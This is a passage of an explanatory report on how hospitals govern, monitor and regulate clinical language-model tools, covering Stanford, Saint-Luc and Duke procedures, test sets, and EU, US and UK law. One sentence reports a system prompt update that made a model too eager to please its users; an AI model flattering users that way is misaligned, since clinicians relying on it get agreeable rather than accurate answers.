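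Review is therefore most likely to work when an experienced clinician has already formed an opinion, can quickly check the answer against an independent source, and still has time to change the decision. A specialist who examines a rash before reading the model's diagnosis is in a good position, as is a pharmacist who compares a proposed dose with the prescription.

Looking up facts in a long record is among the most common uses of these tools in hospitals, but it often meets none of these conditions. In most of the experiments, the physicians had all the facts in front of them and could have answered without the model. The anaesthetist asked about blood thinners because he didn't know, so he had no opinion of his own to compare with the answer, and reading it more carefully would not have helped. He needed a second source, such as the pharmacy's dispensing records or a call to the woman's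 family, and enough time to consult it before the injection.

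## How hospitals decide who reviews reports, what may change and when to stop

On a busy night, an anaesthetist may have no second source to check an answer against and no time to look for one. A hospital therefore also needs staff who look for faults across the answers given to all users and have the authority to change the tool or switch it off. Stanford, Saint-Luc and Duke have published accounts of how they organise this. People who run the systems wrote or co-wrote these accounts, which cover written procedures in much more detail than what happened when staff followed them.

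### How Stanford approves a tool

Stanford's Responsible AI Lifecycle is a set of rules, dating from 2023, for proposing, testing, approving and monitoring AI systems. Staff sort each proposed system into a risk tier and assess whether it is fair, useful and reliable. Where appropriate, they also carry out an ethics assessment, collecting views on the system's benefits, risks and burdens, its fairness to different groups, and whether to tell patients about it.

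Nikesh Kotecha, who heads the hospital's data science team, says in *Nikesh Kotecha on Blueprint for Trust* that the Data Science Executive Committee oversees the process. Senior executives attend committee meetings themselves instead of waiting for a report, according to Christopher Sharp, the chief medical information officer, in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). Their attendance makes it more likely that the people who can stop a project have heard about its faults.

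In August 2025 the ChatEHR team presented its pilot results to the executives, who approved the tool for use across the whole organisation. Shah and colleagues do not report ChatEHR's risk tier, or how many unsupported claims per summary would have led the executives to refuse. One safeguard was the training video for new users. Of 114 people who gave an opinion on it, 99 said it had prepared them to use ChatEHR, but this doesn't show that they check the tool's answers.

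Two earlier Stanford pilots suggest that a committee should approve a model for particular tasks rather than for general use. In an ear, nose and throat clinic, two-thirds of a model's summaries of new patients' histories were usable. In the other pilot, a model drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses, and only one in eight was usable.

### What Stanford monitors after release

Stanford's staff monitor what they call system integrity, performance and impact:

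| Question | What staff measure for the chat window | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system run? | Response times, errors, timeouts, number of users | Most answers arrive within 20 seconds, but those on long records can take 50 |
| Are its answers right? | Common tasks, errors that users report, unsupported claims in summaries | An average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary |
| Does it help? | Clinical or operational benefit, and cost | Model charges of about $1,500 a month, and estimated time savings worth $2.2 million a year |

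Response times come directly from the logs, but the $2.2 million estimate rests mostly on assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that each of about 300 daily questions saves ten minutes of searching, and they value that time at $120 an hour. If each question saved two minutes, the estimate would be about $440,000.

There is better evidence that Stanford's automations are useful, because staff can follow what happens to the patients. The joint care service for surgical patients later saw half of the patients reviewers had confirmed as suitable.

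*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind these measurements. Each monitoring plan sets out what to measure, when to review it, who must act if a figure changes and what they should do. This is better than a dashboard alone because a named person has to respond. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is expensive and that departments often disagree about what counts as success.

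### How Saint-Luc tests changes

At Saint-Luc, the hospital's medical leadership collectively authorised the assistant. The ethics committee classed the project as a study of practice, so the team could release the assistant without a formal trial protocol and keep improving it. This made it easier to repair faults quickly but left much of the checking to the hospital's own staff.

Physician champions, who represent several specialties on EHR matters, helped define the assistant's uses, tested its interface and reviewed it in a one-hour session before launch. They also try each new model before its general release, for longer if the change is large.

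On paper, this gives the champions something close to a veto, since the hospital releases or rejects a model based on their feedback. Griot and colleagues do not mention a model that the champions rejected, so it is unclear how readily the champions would reject one. The champions could also miss a fault. If it affects one answer in 100 and they see 100 answers between them, there is a 37% chance that none of them will encounter it.

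The hospital records which version of the model produced each answer and tracks changes to the software that retrieves data for the model. If someone complains that an answer left out a drug, staff can check whether the model or the retrieval software had recently changed.

Users left 100 negative ratings in just over five months of hospital-wide use, or about 20 a month, which is a manageable number to review at the monthly meetings. But because users rate so few answers, Griot and colleagues conclude that ratings alone are not enough to supervise the assistant. For the future, they suggest sampling conversations at random and having a second model look for unsafe answers.

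### One serious report, from click to closure

The fullest published procedure for handling a serious report is Duke's. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes it alongside recommendations that draw on a workshop with hospitals, developers and regulators. Economou works for Duke Health's AI governance programme, and the paper does not give the number of reports Duke has handled.

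If the anaesthetist's complaint about the missing clopidogrel went through this procedure, it would have some documented steps and some gaps:

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The anaesthetist files an ordinary patient safety report and flags that AI was involved | Duke's procedure |
| Triage | A clinician who reviews AI events and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety review | Duke's procedure |
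| Severity | The clinical reviewer records how serious the event was and what harm it could have caused | Duke's procedure |
| Other patients | Staff search the logs for answers with the same fault | Suggestion made here |
| Restriction or rollback | The hospital pauses the tool or limits what it can do | Recommendation by Joyce and colleagues |
| Repair | The tool's clinical owner and technical owner make the change | Duke's procedure |
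| Reply | The reviewer tells the anaesthetist what was wrong and what has changed | Suggestion made here |

Somebody has to pick out the serious thumbs-down ratings and pass them on as patient safety reports. Joyce and colleagues recommend thumbs buttons as an early warning, but a complaint about a patient due for a spinal injection can't wait for a monthly meeting. Sorting complaints as they arrive, as Saint-Luc does, reduces the delay.

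Severity is hard to rate because the nurse found the clopidogrel in time. Duke's categories include harm, mitigated harm and near miss, and a reviewer who looked only at the outcome would choose one of the milder ones. The potential harm was permanent paralysis, which would be level 4 on Stanford's five-level scale for summaries. That level covers injuries that substantially interfere with a person's functional ability. Duke's reviewers sensibly record both actual severity and potential harm, and the potential harm should determine how urgently staff respond.

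No published procedure appears to exist for finding other patients affected by the same fault, but hospitals with good logs could do it. Shah and colleagues counted 23,633 answers from ChatEHR in the twelve weeks after its launch, so a fault that lasted a month could have affected any of roughly 8,500 answers. If the software had fetched only the last 30 days of notes, staff could search the logs for questions about current medicines, rerun them with a longer time range and compare the answers. The search should cover all medicines, not only clopidogrel, because the same fault could hide insulin or a drug for epilepsy. Staff would then contact the clinicians of any patients still at risk, starting with patients due for surgery.

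Wrong answers can also spread through the patient's record. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, slides from an April 2026 workshop at the US National Academies, Lee warns that the next AI summary may treat an error in a note as confirmed history. If another doctor had pasted "stopped blood thinners four days ago" into the woman's notes, fixing the retrieval software would not remove it. Staff therefore need to correct the notes as well as the tool before they close the report.

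### When to restrict the tool or switch it off

Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals plan before launch how they would pause or disable a tool and how clinicians would work without it. The Digital Medicine Society recommends an escalation plan that goes from pausing a model to recalibrating it and finally retiring it. Neither recommendation specifies how many errors should trigger a pause, and neither Shah and colleagues nor Griot and colleagues specify this for their own tools.

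It would be safer for a hospital to restrict a model's use after one confirmed answer that could have killed or paralysed a patient, and to keep the restriction until staff understand the cause, than to wait for serious errors to reach a set percentage. It can take thousands of reviews to notice that a rare error has become twice as common.

The restriction could be narrow. If last week's release introduced the fault, the hospital could return to the previous version. If the fault affected only questions about medicines, the tool could decline those questions and direct clinicians to the medication list and outside letters. If staff couldn't tell which answers were affected, they would have to switch the tool off.

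Switching it off has risks too, because clinicians would go back to searching by hand and might miss the same letter. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI to maintain their skills. This practice would also make a sudden pause safer.

The published procedures also lack a step for telling clinicians what came of their reports. Stanford's team announces problems and answers recurring questions in its Microsoft Teams channel, but this is not the same as replying to the person who complained. Two sentences could explain that the software had searched only 30 days of notes and now searches two years. Clinicians who never hear back may decide that reporting is pointless, although nobody seems to have tested whether replies raise the feedback rate.

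A report can also help other hospitals, since they may have bought the same product. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to AI errors, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026).

### When a supplier replaces the model

Hospitals don't always control when a model changes. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) notes that people who use a model through a chat window often can't tell which version they have. It mentions a system prompt update that made a model too eager to please its users.

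In an article by Alyx Arnett for the trade magazine *24×7*, the radiology researcher Felix Busch suggests asking suppliers whether they announce updates and whether the hospital can lock the model's version, test a change or reverse it. Francisco Rodriguez Campos of ECRI adds that new versions do not always perform better than old ones.

A new model can upset parts of the system that nobody has touched, because developers wrote and tested those parts with the old model. A reasonable set of tests would include:

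| What to test again | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Questions that once produced a serious error | The old fault returns |
| The system prompt | The new model interprets the same instructions differently |
| Very long records | The new model overlooks different parts of the text |
| Omissions and unsupported claims, counted separately | One falls while the other rises |
| Results for different groups of patients | A better average hides a decline for one group |
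| Links to sources and response times | Clinicians can no longer check answers quickly |

Stanford reports that staff test its automations on a set of cases with answers that clinicians have checked, and rerun the set whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the model. They also extract some of the test patients' records again from time to time and compare them with the original extracts, which can reveal a fault in the data supply. The chat window is harder to test because users can ask it anything.

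The hospital may also need to retest even when the model hasn't changed. The American Medical Association gives the example of an AI tool that uses a mortality index. If the inputs to that index change, the tool will give clinicians different information, and they may make different decisions.

### Why fixed test sets go stale

A fixed test set helps show whether an old fault has returned, but it gradually stops resembling real use. At Saint-Luc, help with diagnosis made up 25% of conversations in the pilot and 11% after the hospital-wide launch, while note writing rose from 15% to 21%. A test set that matched the pilot would therefore have given too much weight to diagnosis and too little to notes.

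A fixed test set can hide a decline when the mix of questions clinicians ask changes. Suppose a tool answers 95% of familiar questions correctly and 80% of a newer kind. If newer questions make up a tenth of the test set, the tool scores 93.5%. If they later make up half of what clinicians ask, the tool answers only 87.5% of clinicians' questions correctly, but its test score is still 93.5%.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems. Users change how they phrase questions as they gain experience with a model, and test questions can end up in a model's training data, which inflates its score. Most of these researchers work for Google, which sells such models, but they also argue that complaints are unlikely to be enough for monitoring. The correct answer to an old test question can also change, for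 example when a new guideline sets a different wait between the last dose of clopidogrel and a spinal injection.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends combining fixed cases with clinicians' reviews of fresh ones. Software that checks answers should be tested the same way, because only fresh cases can show whether it is still reliable on the questions clinicians now ask.

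### Do staff have time to act on what they find?

Lee argues that many of these safeguards are theatre. Lee's slides describe monitoring as "dashboards no one has staff to act on" and human review as a physician who spends five seconds on an answer while managing five other things. The slides include no data on either point, but the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) writes that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

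Reviewing a serious event takes more staff time than reading a complaint. Saint-Luc's 20 negative ratings a month would take ten hours to read if each needed half an hour. Duke's procedure for a serious event involves at least a clinical reviewer, a central monitor and the tool's two owners. A one-hour meeting of those four would take four hours of staff time, in addition to the time needed to review the patient's record.

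Random audits cost even more. At ten minutes per answer, reviewing 100 answers a month would take a physician almost 17 hours. At the $120 an hour that Shah and colleagues use, that would cost $2,000, more than Stanford pays each month to run ChatEHR's models. A hospital that budgets only for the software will therefore greatly underestimate the cost.

Hospitals have responded to this criticism mainly by designing better monitoring systems. Vanderbilt University's *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes dashboards designed around the needs of the staff who would use them, with short summaries that expand to show more detail. Staff at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) began with a small set of feasible measures and piloted them on AI scribes, according to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*. The university is also building language models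 that pick out critical safety events from physicians' comments. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes saving effort by centrally monitoring general capabilities, such as summarising, instead of monitoring every tool separately. It also recommends naming a person responsible for finding the cause when performance declines.

These are sensible responses to the complaint about dashboards, but none of these hospitals has published figures on how often staff look at the dashboards or how many warnings lead to a change. Hospitals could gather some evidence with a drill in which staff file a fictitious report of a dangerous answer and time how long it takes to reach somebody who can switch the tool off.

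Stanford is using training to address five-second reviews on the wards, which better dashboards do not prevent. It also plans to link each fact to its place in the record and to flag uncertain answers. The links should make checking faster, but they won't reveal omissions.

### Monitoring by patient group

An average can hide poor results for some patients. If a tool makes a serious error in 5% of answers, the rate could be 4% for nine-tenths of patients and 14% for the rest. Random sampling may not reveal this, because a sample of 300 answers would include only about 30 from the smaller group. The hospital would have to sample extra answers from that group.

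Joyce and colleagues recommend treating such differences as a safety problem, and they mention place of residence and insurance as well as race. For a tool that searches records, it also makes sense to compare patients treated at one hospital with those treated at several. The woman with the broken hip was at risk because her cardiologist worked elsewhere.

Fewer hospitals evaluate AI for bias (44%) than for accuracy (65%), according to figures that Jodyn Platt of the University of Michigan presented at the National Academies workshop. Stanford's ethics assessments are meant to identify groups to monitor, but Shah and colleagues report no results by patient group for the chat window. In its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, the World Health Organization asks governments to require independent audits after large-scale release, with results published by group, such as by age or disability.

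### Telling patients

Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, as Joyce and colleagues point out, but they can't report an AI error if they don't know staff used AI. In survey results Platt presented, 95.2% of respondents wanted to know when AI was used in their care, and 62.7% considered this very important.

At the workshop, Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, described another case, in which a patient had serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. They had decided to stop it, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." A patient who read that note and knew that software had drafted it would have had a good chance of catching the mistake.

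Stanford has a public website about its use of AI, and Shah and colleagues also recommend specific notices when AI influences a decision about care. A website is easy to maintain, but patients can't learn from it whether a doctor used the tool for them. They would soon tire of a notice for every question, since doctors often ask only to look up a fact. A reasonable compromise would be a general notice on admission and a specific one when a model drafts a document or contributes to a treatment decision, with instructions for reporting mistakes.

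### Professional guidance and certification

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued joint guidance in September 2025. It covers governance, transparency, data security, safety reporting, and checks for risk and bias. The guidance is not binding, according to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues. According to Joyce and colleagues, the guidance counts unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as safety events, so the anaesthetist's report would qualify even though no injury occurred.

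In June 2026 CHAI published more detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for hospitals that follow good practice, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the certificate covers an organisation's governance, not its individual AI products. A hospital could therefore hold the certificate and still use a tool that often leaves out important drugs.

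English hospitals work under a more specific safety standard, DCB0160, which requires a clinical safety officer and a log of known hazards. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes refers hospitals to this standard. It makes a named clinician responsible for safety, and Joyce and colleagues find that this kind of accountability is often lacking for AI tools in the US.

Hackensack Meridian Health was the first organisation to earn the Joint Commission's certificate, according to Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*. It did so in August 2026, too recently to know whether certified hospitals find dangerous answers sooner than others do.

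## Medical device law, data protection and liability for harm

The Joint Commission's certificate is voluntary, but hospitals must comply with the law on medical devices, patient data and negligence. Legislators wrote most of that law before hospitals used language models. No court appears to have published a ruling on a patient injured because a clinician followed a model's advice, so parts of this section are legal argument, not settled law.

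### When a language model is a medical device

Regulators decide whether software is a medical device mainly by what its maker intends it to do, judging by its instructions and marketing. So the same model can be an ordinary writing aid in an office and part of a medical device in a hospital.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Software that only stores documents, or finds them by matching search terms, is not a device. In a 2017 case brought by Philips and the French trade association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a program that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a device, even though it does not act on the body.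 A language model that reads a patient's record and suggests a dose would be hard to distinguish from that program.

The MDR sorts devices into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, software is at least class IIa if clinicians use its information to decide on diagnosis or treatment. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Before software in class IIa or above goes on sale, an independent assessor called a notified body normally has to check the manufacturer's work.

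US law starts from a similar definition, but in 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which are based on older EU law. They leave much software in class I, where manufacturers certify their own products. The British regulator, the MHRA, plans to move more software into higher classes.

| Task | European Union | United States | Great Britain |
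|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a document in the record | Usually not a device | Usually not a device | Usually not a device |
| Summarising the record | A device if the maker intends it to inform diagnosis or treatment | Usually not a device if clinicians can check the basis | Probably a device if a generative model writes the summary |
| Advising on treatment | A device, class IIa or higher | Depends on urgency, the data used and the form of the advice | A device, often class I |

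The British entry for summaries follows NHS England's guidance on AI scribes, which treats generative summarising as likely to make a product a device.

These tasks are treated differently because a clinician who receives a document can read it, while a summary leaves things out and advice adds a conclusion. The distinction works badly for some questions. When the anaesthetist asked whether the woman with the broken hip was on blood thinners, he was looking up a fact, but he would use the answer to decide whether to put a needle near her spine.

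An assistant with a chat window is even harder to classify, because users choose what to use it for. At Saint-Luc, 11% of conversations after the hospital-wide launch were for decision support. If the hospital had described the assistant as only a documentation aid, its logs would have been evidence against that description.

### Saint-Luc's in-house device

Griot and colleagues report that Saint-Luc notified the Belgian medicines agency and declared the assistant a class IIa device made in-house under Article 5(5) of the MDR. Article 5(5) lets a hospital make a device for its own patients without review by a notified body or the CE mark that commercial devices carry. The declaration is the hospital's own statement that it meets the conditions and does not mean the agency tested or approved the assistant.

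The device must still meet the MDR's general requirements for safety and performance. Article 5(5) adds these main conditions:

| Condition | What it involves for a language model |
|---|---|
| No transfer to another legal entity | The hospital cannot sell or give the assistant to a separate hospital |
| A quality management system | Written procedures for changing the prompt, the retrieval software or the model |
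| No equivalent device on the market meets the patients' needs as well | A written justification, which may weaken as companies release new products |
| A public declaration | The hospital names itself and the device, and explains any safety requirement it does not fully meet |
| Technical documentation | The intended purpose, design and performance data, in enough detail for an inspector |
| Review of experience from clinical use | Staff examine what happens in practice and correct faults |

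The last condition legally requires a hospital that uses this route to have some form of feedback loop. A rating button alone would hardly satisfy this requirement, because clinicians rate so few answers.

The condition about equivalent products is probably the hardest to meet. Griot and colleagues explain that the hospital hosts its own medical applications because suppliers' services don't allow enough customisation and validation. That is a sensible reason, but the condition concerns the needs of a specific group of patients, not the hospital's wish for control. The paper does not set out the formal justification.

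The choice of class IIa is also debatable. If an omission like the missing clopidogrel could leave a patient paralysed, a strict reading of Rule 11 points to class III. The hospital could reply that it intends the assistant for finding and summarising information, and that clinicians check its sources. The class matters less for an in-house device because no notified body is involved, but an inspector could still ask the hospital to explain its choice.

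Saint-Luc runs Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its own server. The hospital became a device manufacturer by building a medical system around the model, even though it did not change the weights. The server cost $400,000, though the hospital also uses it for research and for coding diagnoses. Griot and colleagues estimate that smaller models could run on hardware costing under $50,000. Neither figure includes staff time for the documentation.

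Fine-tuning would add to that work, because the hospital would have to document the training data, test the new version against the safety requirements and update its file. A hospital that fine-tunes a commercial device takes on even more work, because anyone who modifies a device in a way that could affect its compliance assumes the manufacturer's obligations.

Griot and colleagues list deployment at several sites, followed by repeated fine-tuning, as next steps. Deploying the assistant at sites within the same legal entity would not be a problem. Giving it to a separate hospital would break the first condition in the table, so either Saint-Luc would need to have it assessed by a notified body, or the other hospital would have to build and document its own version.

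### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A medical device that uses AI counts as high-risk if the law requires a notified body to assess it. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, or MDCG (2025), concludes that devices in class IIa and above meet this test and that in-house devices under Article 5(5) don't. The same assistant would be high-risk if Saint-Luc bought it from a company. The MDCG's interpretation is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

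Griot and colleagues write that the hospital followed the high-risk requirements anyway, with technical documentation, version control, user training and safeguards against over-reliance. The Act also separately lists certain uses as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients, so an in-house tool could become high-risk if it were used in one of those ways.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that legislators rejected a proposal to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through device law. Both sets of rules will therefore apply, although the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it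 will waive AI Act duties that device law already covers.

For a commercial clinical language model, the main duties will be:

| Subject | Provider (usually the developer) | Deployer (usually the hospital) |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that users can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it |
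| Logs | Build in automatic recording and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Risks and incidents | Monitor the system after release, correct faults and report serious incidents | Monitor use, suspend it if it poses a serious risk, and inform the provider and the authorities |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints the articles containing these duties, with the July changes. A hospital that assigns oversight to a physician with no time to read the model's answers would find it hard to argue that it had complied.

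Reports of physical harm from commercial medical devices will continue to fall under device law. Manufacturers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 for a serious threat to public health. The MDR's definition of a serious incident includes malfunctions that might have led to serious harm, while the AI Act's definition requires actual harm. If a fault in a commercial tool had hidden the clopidogrel, the manufacturer would have to report it under the MDR even though the nurse found the box in time. In-house devices are exempt from the MDR's reporting rules, though national law may impose others.

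Systems already in service when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt from them until their design changes significantly. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals. The Act does not specify how much fine-tuning counts as a significant change, so a hospital that retrains an exempt model every few months risks losing the exemption without noticing.

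A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns a general product into one, can also become its provider and take on all the duties in the middle column. The July regulation requires the original provider to share documentation and known failure modes and to give technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Hospitals should check for such a clause before they build on a general chatbot.

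The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it. It exempts many free open-source components, but not general-purpose AI models. A hospital that downloads an open model may find no one willing to sign such an agreement.

### The FDA's guidance on decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains Congress's exclusion in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued on 29 January 2026. Software escapes regulation as a device if it meets four criteria:

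- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as notes, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

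The FDA's examples show where it draws the line:

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Summarises a patient's data for a clinician | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria |
| Ranks treatment options for an irregular heartbeat | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria |
| Recommends one antibiotic, the only clinically appropriate choice | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
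| Predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours | A device |
| Assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote | A device |
| Looks for signs of deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings | A device |

Digoxin is a heart drug, and the software in that example uses only the patient's symptoms, diagnosis and blood level. The software is a device because it directs treatment and the decision is urgent. The FDA reasons that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they have no time to consider other information. Different rows of this table could apply to a hospital chat tool within a single conversation.

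The antibiotic example reflects a policy change in January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it imposed conditions that Congress had not written. The FDA still treats software that gives a single recommendation as a device, but does not enforce its device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it does not define. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the agency can still decide to enforce them for one product or a whole category.

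Language models don't fit the fourth criterion well. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they validated the software and how its logic applies to the patient. A developer can report test results and link to the source documents, but can't reliably explain why a model mentioned one drug and left out another. None of the FDA's examples mentions a language model.

The FDA also recommends that software indicate when expected information is missing. In the broken-hip case, if the tool had displayed "No records from other hospitals were available", the anaesthetist would have had a reason to call the cardiologist.

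### Fine-tuning under a change plan

In the US, the manufacturer of an AI device normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

According to guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a predetermined change control plan describes the planned changes to a device, how they will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

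Repeated fine-tuning can fit such a plan if the manufacturer specifies it narrowly enough. For example, a company might propose to retrain a dosing model every three months on corrected answers about the same drugs and kinds of patient, and to release a new version only if its rate of harmful doses on a protected test set stayed below a fixed limit. A plan to fine-tune on whatever clinicians dislike would be too open-ended, because neither the company nor the FDA could predict what would change. Planning for a supplier's next model would also be difficult, because nobody yet knows its abilities and faults.

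The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider planned and included in the first assessment do not require a new one.

A tool that meets all four FDA criteria is not a device, so it needs no plan. A US hospital could therefore fine-tune a record summariser every week without asking the agency, as long as it still met the criteria afterwards. The hospital's own tests would then be the main protection for patients.

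### Patient data in ratings and comments

A thumbs-down is not anonymous, because the log connects it to a question, an answer, a patient and a clinician. Comments can reveal more. When Griot and colleagues published the pilot's feedback, they removed dates and surgical measurements from the comment about eye surgery and replaced a family doctor's name with "XY". To protect patients' anonymity, they also classified conversations using only the first message and the title, so the classification gives no information about the quality of the answers.

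The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers providing care and managing health services. Others cover research and maintaining high standards of quality and safety in healthcare, usually on the basis of a specific law. A hospital must also define its purpose for collecting data, and it can't assume that permission for one purpose extends to another.

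In the US, the HIPAA privacy rule lets hospitals use patient records for treatment and for "health care operations", which include improving the quality of care. Using them for research generally requires the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board.

| Use of a logged complaint | Under the GDPR | Under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the patient's notes | Part of care | Treatment |
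| Checking whether the tool is safe | Usually fits managing or ensuring the quality of care | Health care operations |
| Fine-tuning the hospital's own model | Needs its own assessment of purpose and legal basis | May be operations if the aim is to improve the hospital's care, but may be research |
| Letting a supplier train a model it sells to others | Needs a separate legal basis and a contract that allows it | Usually needs patients' authorisation or data stripped of identifying details |

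English law adds a duty of confidentiality. Patients implicitly agree that staff may share their information to treat them, but this consent does not normally cover training a model.

The strongest argument for letting hospitals train models on complaints is that patients benefit from a safer tool, and that nobody objects when doctors learn from past cases. But a model, unlike a doctor's memory, can be copied and sent to another hospital. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If someone could extract patients' details from the weights, sharing the weights with another hospital could count as disclosing the data.

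Before launch, Saint-Luc completed a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires when processing is likely to pose a high risk to people. The assessment confirmed that no patient data would leave the hospital's infrastructure. Hosting a model locally avoids many of the problems of sending records to a supplier, but the hospital would still need a legal basis for training the model on those records.

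The July 2026 regulation allows providers and deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, not share the data with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A hospital could use this permission to check whether a tool makes more errors for one ethnic group, but not to build a general collection of training data.

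### A harmful dose

Suppose a man with a blood clot in his lung also has severe kidney disease. A language model suggests the standard dose of the anticoagulant enoxaparin, given twice a day. His kidneys clear the drug slowly, so he should receive that dose only once a day. A physician signs the order, and two days later the man has a brain bleed that leaves him disabled.

In most legal systems, he could consider three kinds of claim:

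| Defendant | His argument | A likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | A competent physician would have checked kidney function before prescribing | The error was hard to detect, or the bleed would have happened at the correct dose |
| Hospital | It is responsible for its employee, and it chose, configured or monitored the tool badly | The tool was reasonably safe, and staff had clear instructions to check its answers |
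| Developer | The software was defective or lacked adequate warnings | The hospital used it for an excluded purpose or failed to supply the kidney results |

The claim against the physician is the simplest. The man has to prove that the physician's care fell below a reasonable professional standard and that this caused the injury. Adjusting enoxaparin for poor kidney function is standard advice in the drug's prescribing information, and his kidney test result was presumably in his chart. Blaming the model would be as poor a defence as blaming an outdated textbook.

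Hospitals are usually liable for negligence by their employees. In the US, however, many hospital physicians are independent contractors, so a claim that the hospital itself was negligent can matter more. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed such a claim in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), after nurses and the hospital failed to act on signs that a patient's leg was losing its blood supply in a plaster cast. The court also allowed the jury to consider accreditation standards and the hospital's bylaws as evidence of proper care. By the same reasoning, a claimant could use voluntary AI guidance, or a hospital's monitoring plan, to show what the hospital should have done.

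The claim against the developer is less predictable, because courts have often distinguished a faulty product from wrong information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product just because it contained inaccurate health advice. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. A developer could argue that a wrong dose is also only information. The patient would reply that the software generated the dose from his own record, which makes it much more like a faulty calculator than a newspaper column.

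In May 2025, a US federal judge in Florida accepted part of a similar argument in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's death. The judge allowed product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling about a consumer product and did not establish that the company was liable.

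The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon put European claimants in a stronger position. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI. Patients will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.

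The directive also affects hospitals, because its definition of a manufacturer includes an organisation that develops a product for its own use. Under the old directive, the Court of Justice treated a French hospital as a service provider, not a producer, when its heated mattress burned a patient. Under the new one, a hospital that builds its own assistant could be strictly liable as the manufacturer, although a public hospital might argue that its care is not a commercial activity. Saint-Luc put its assistant into service before the new rules start, but a substantial modification could bring it under them.

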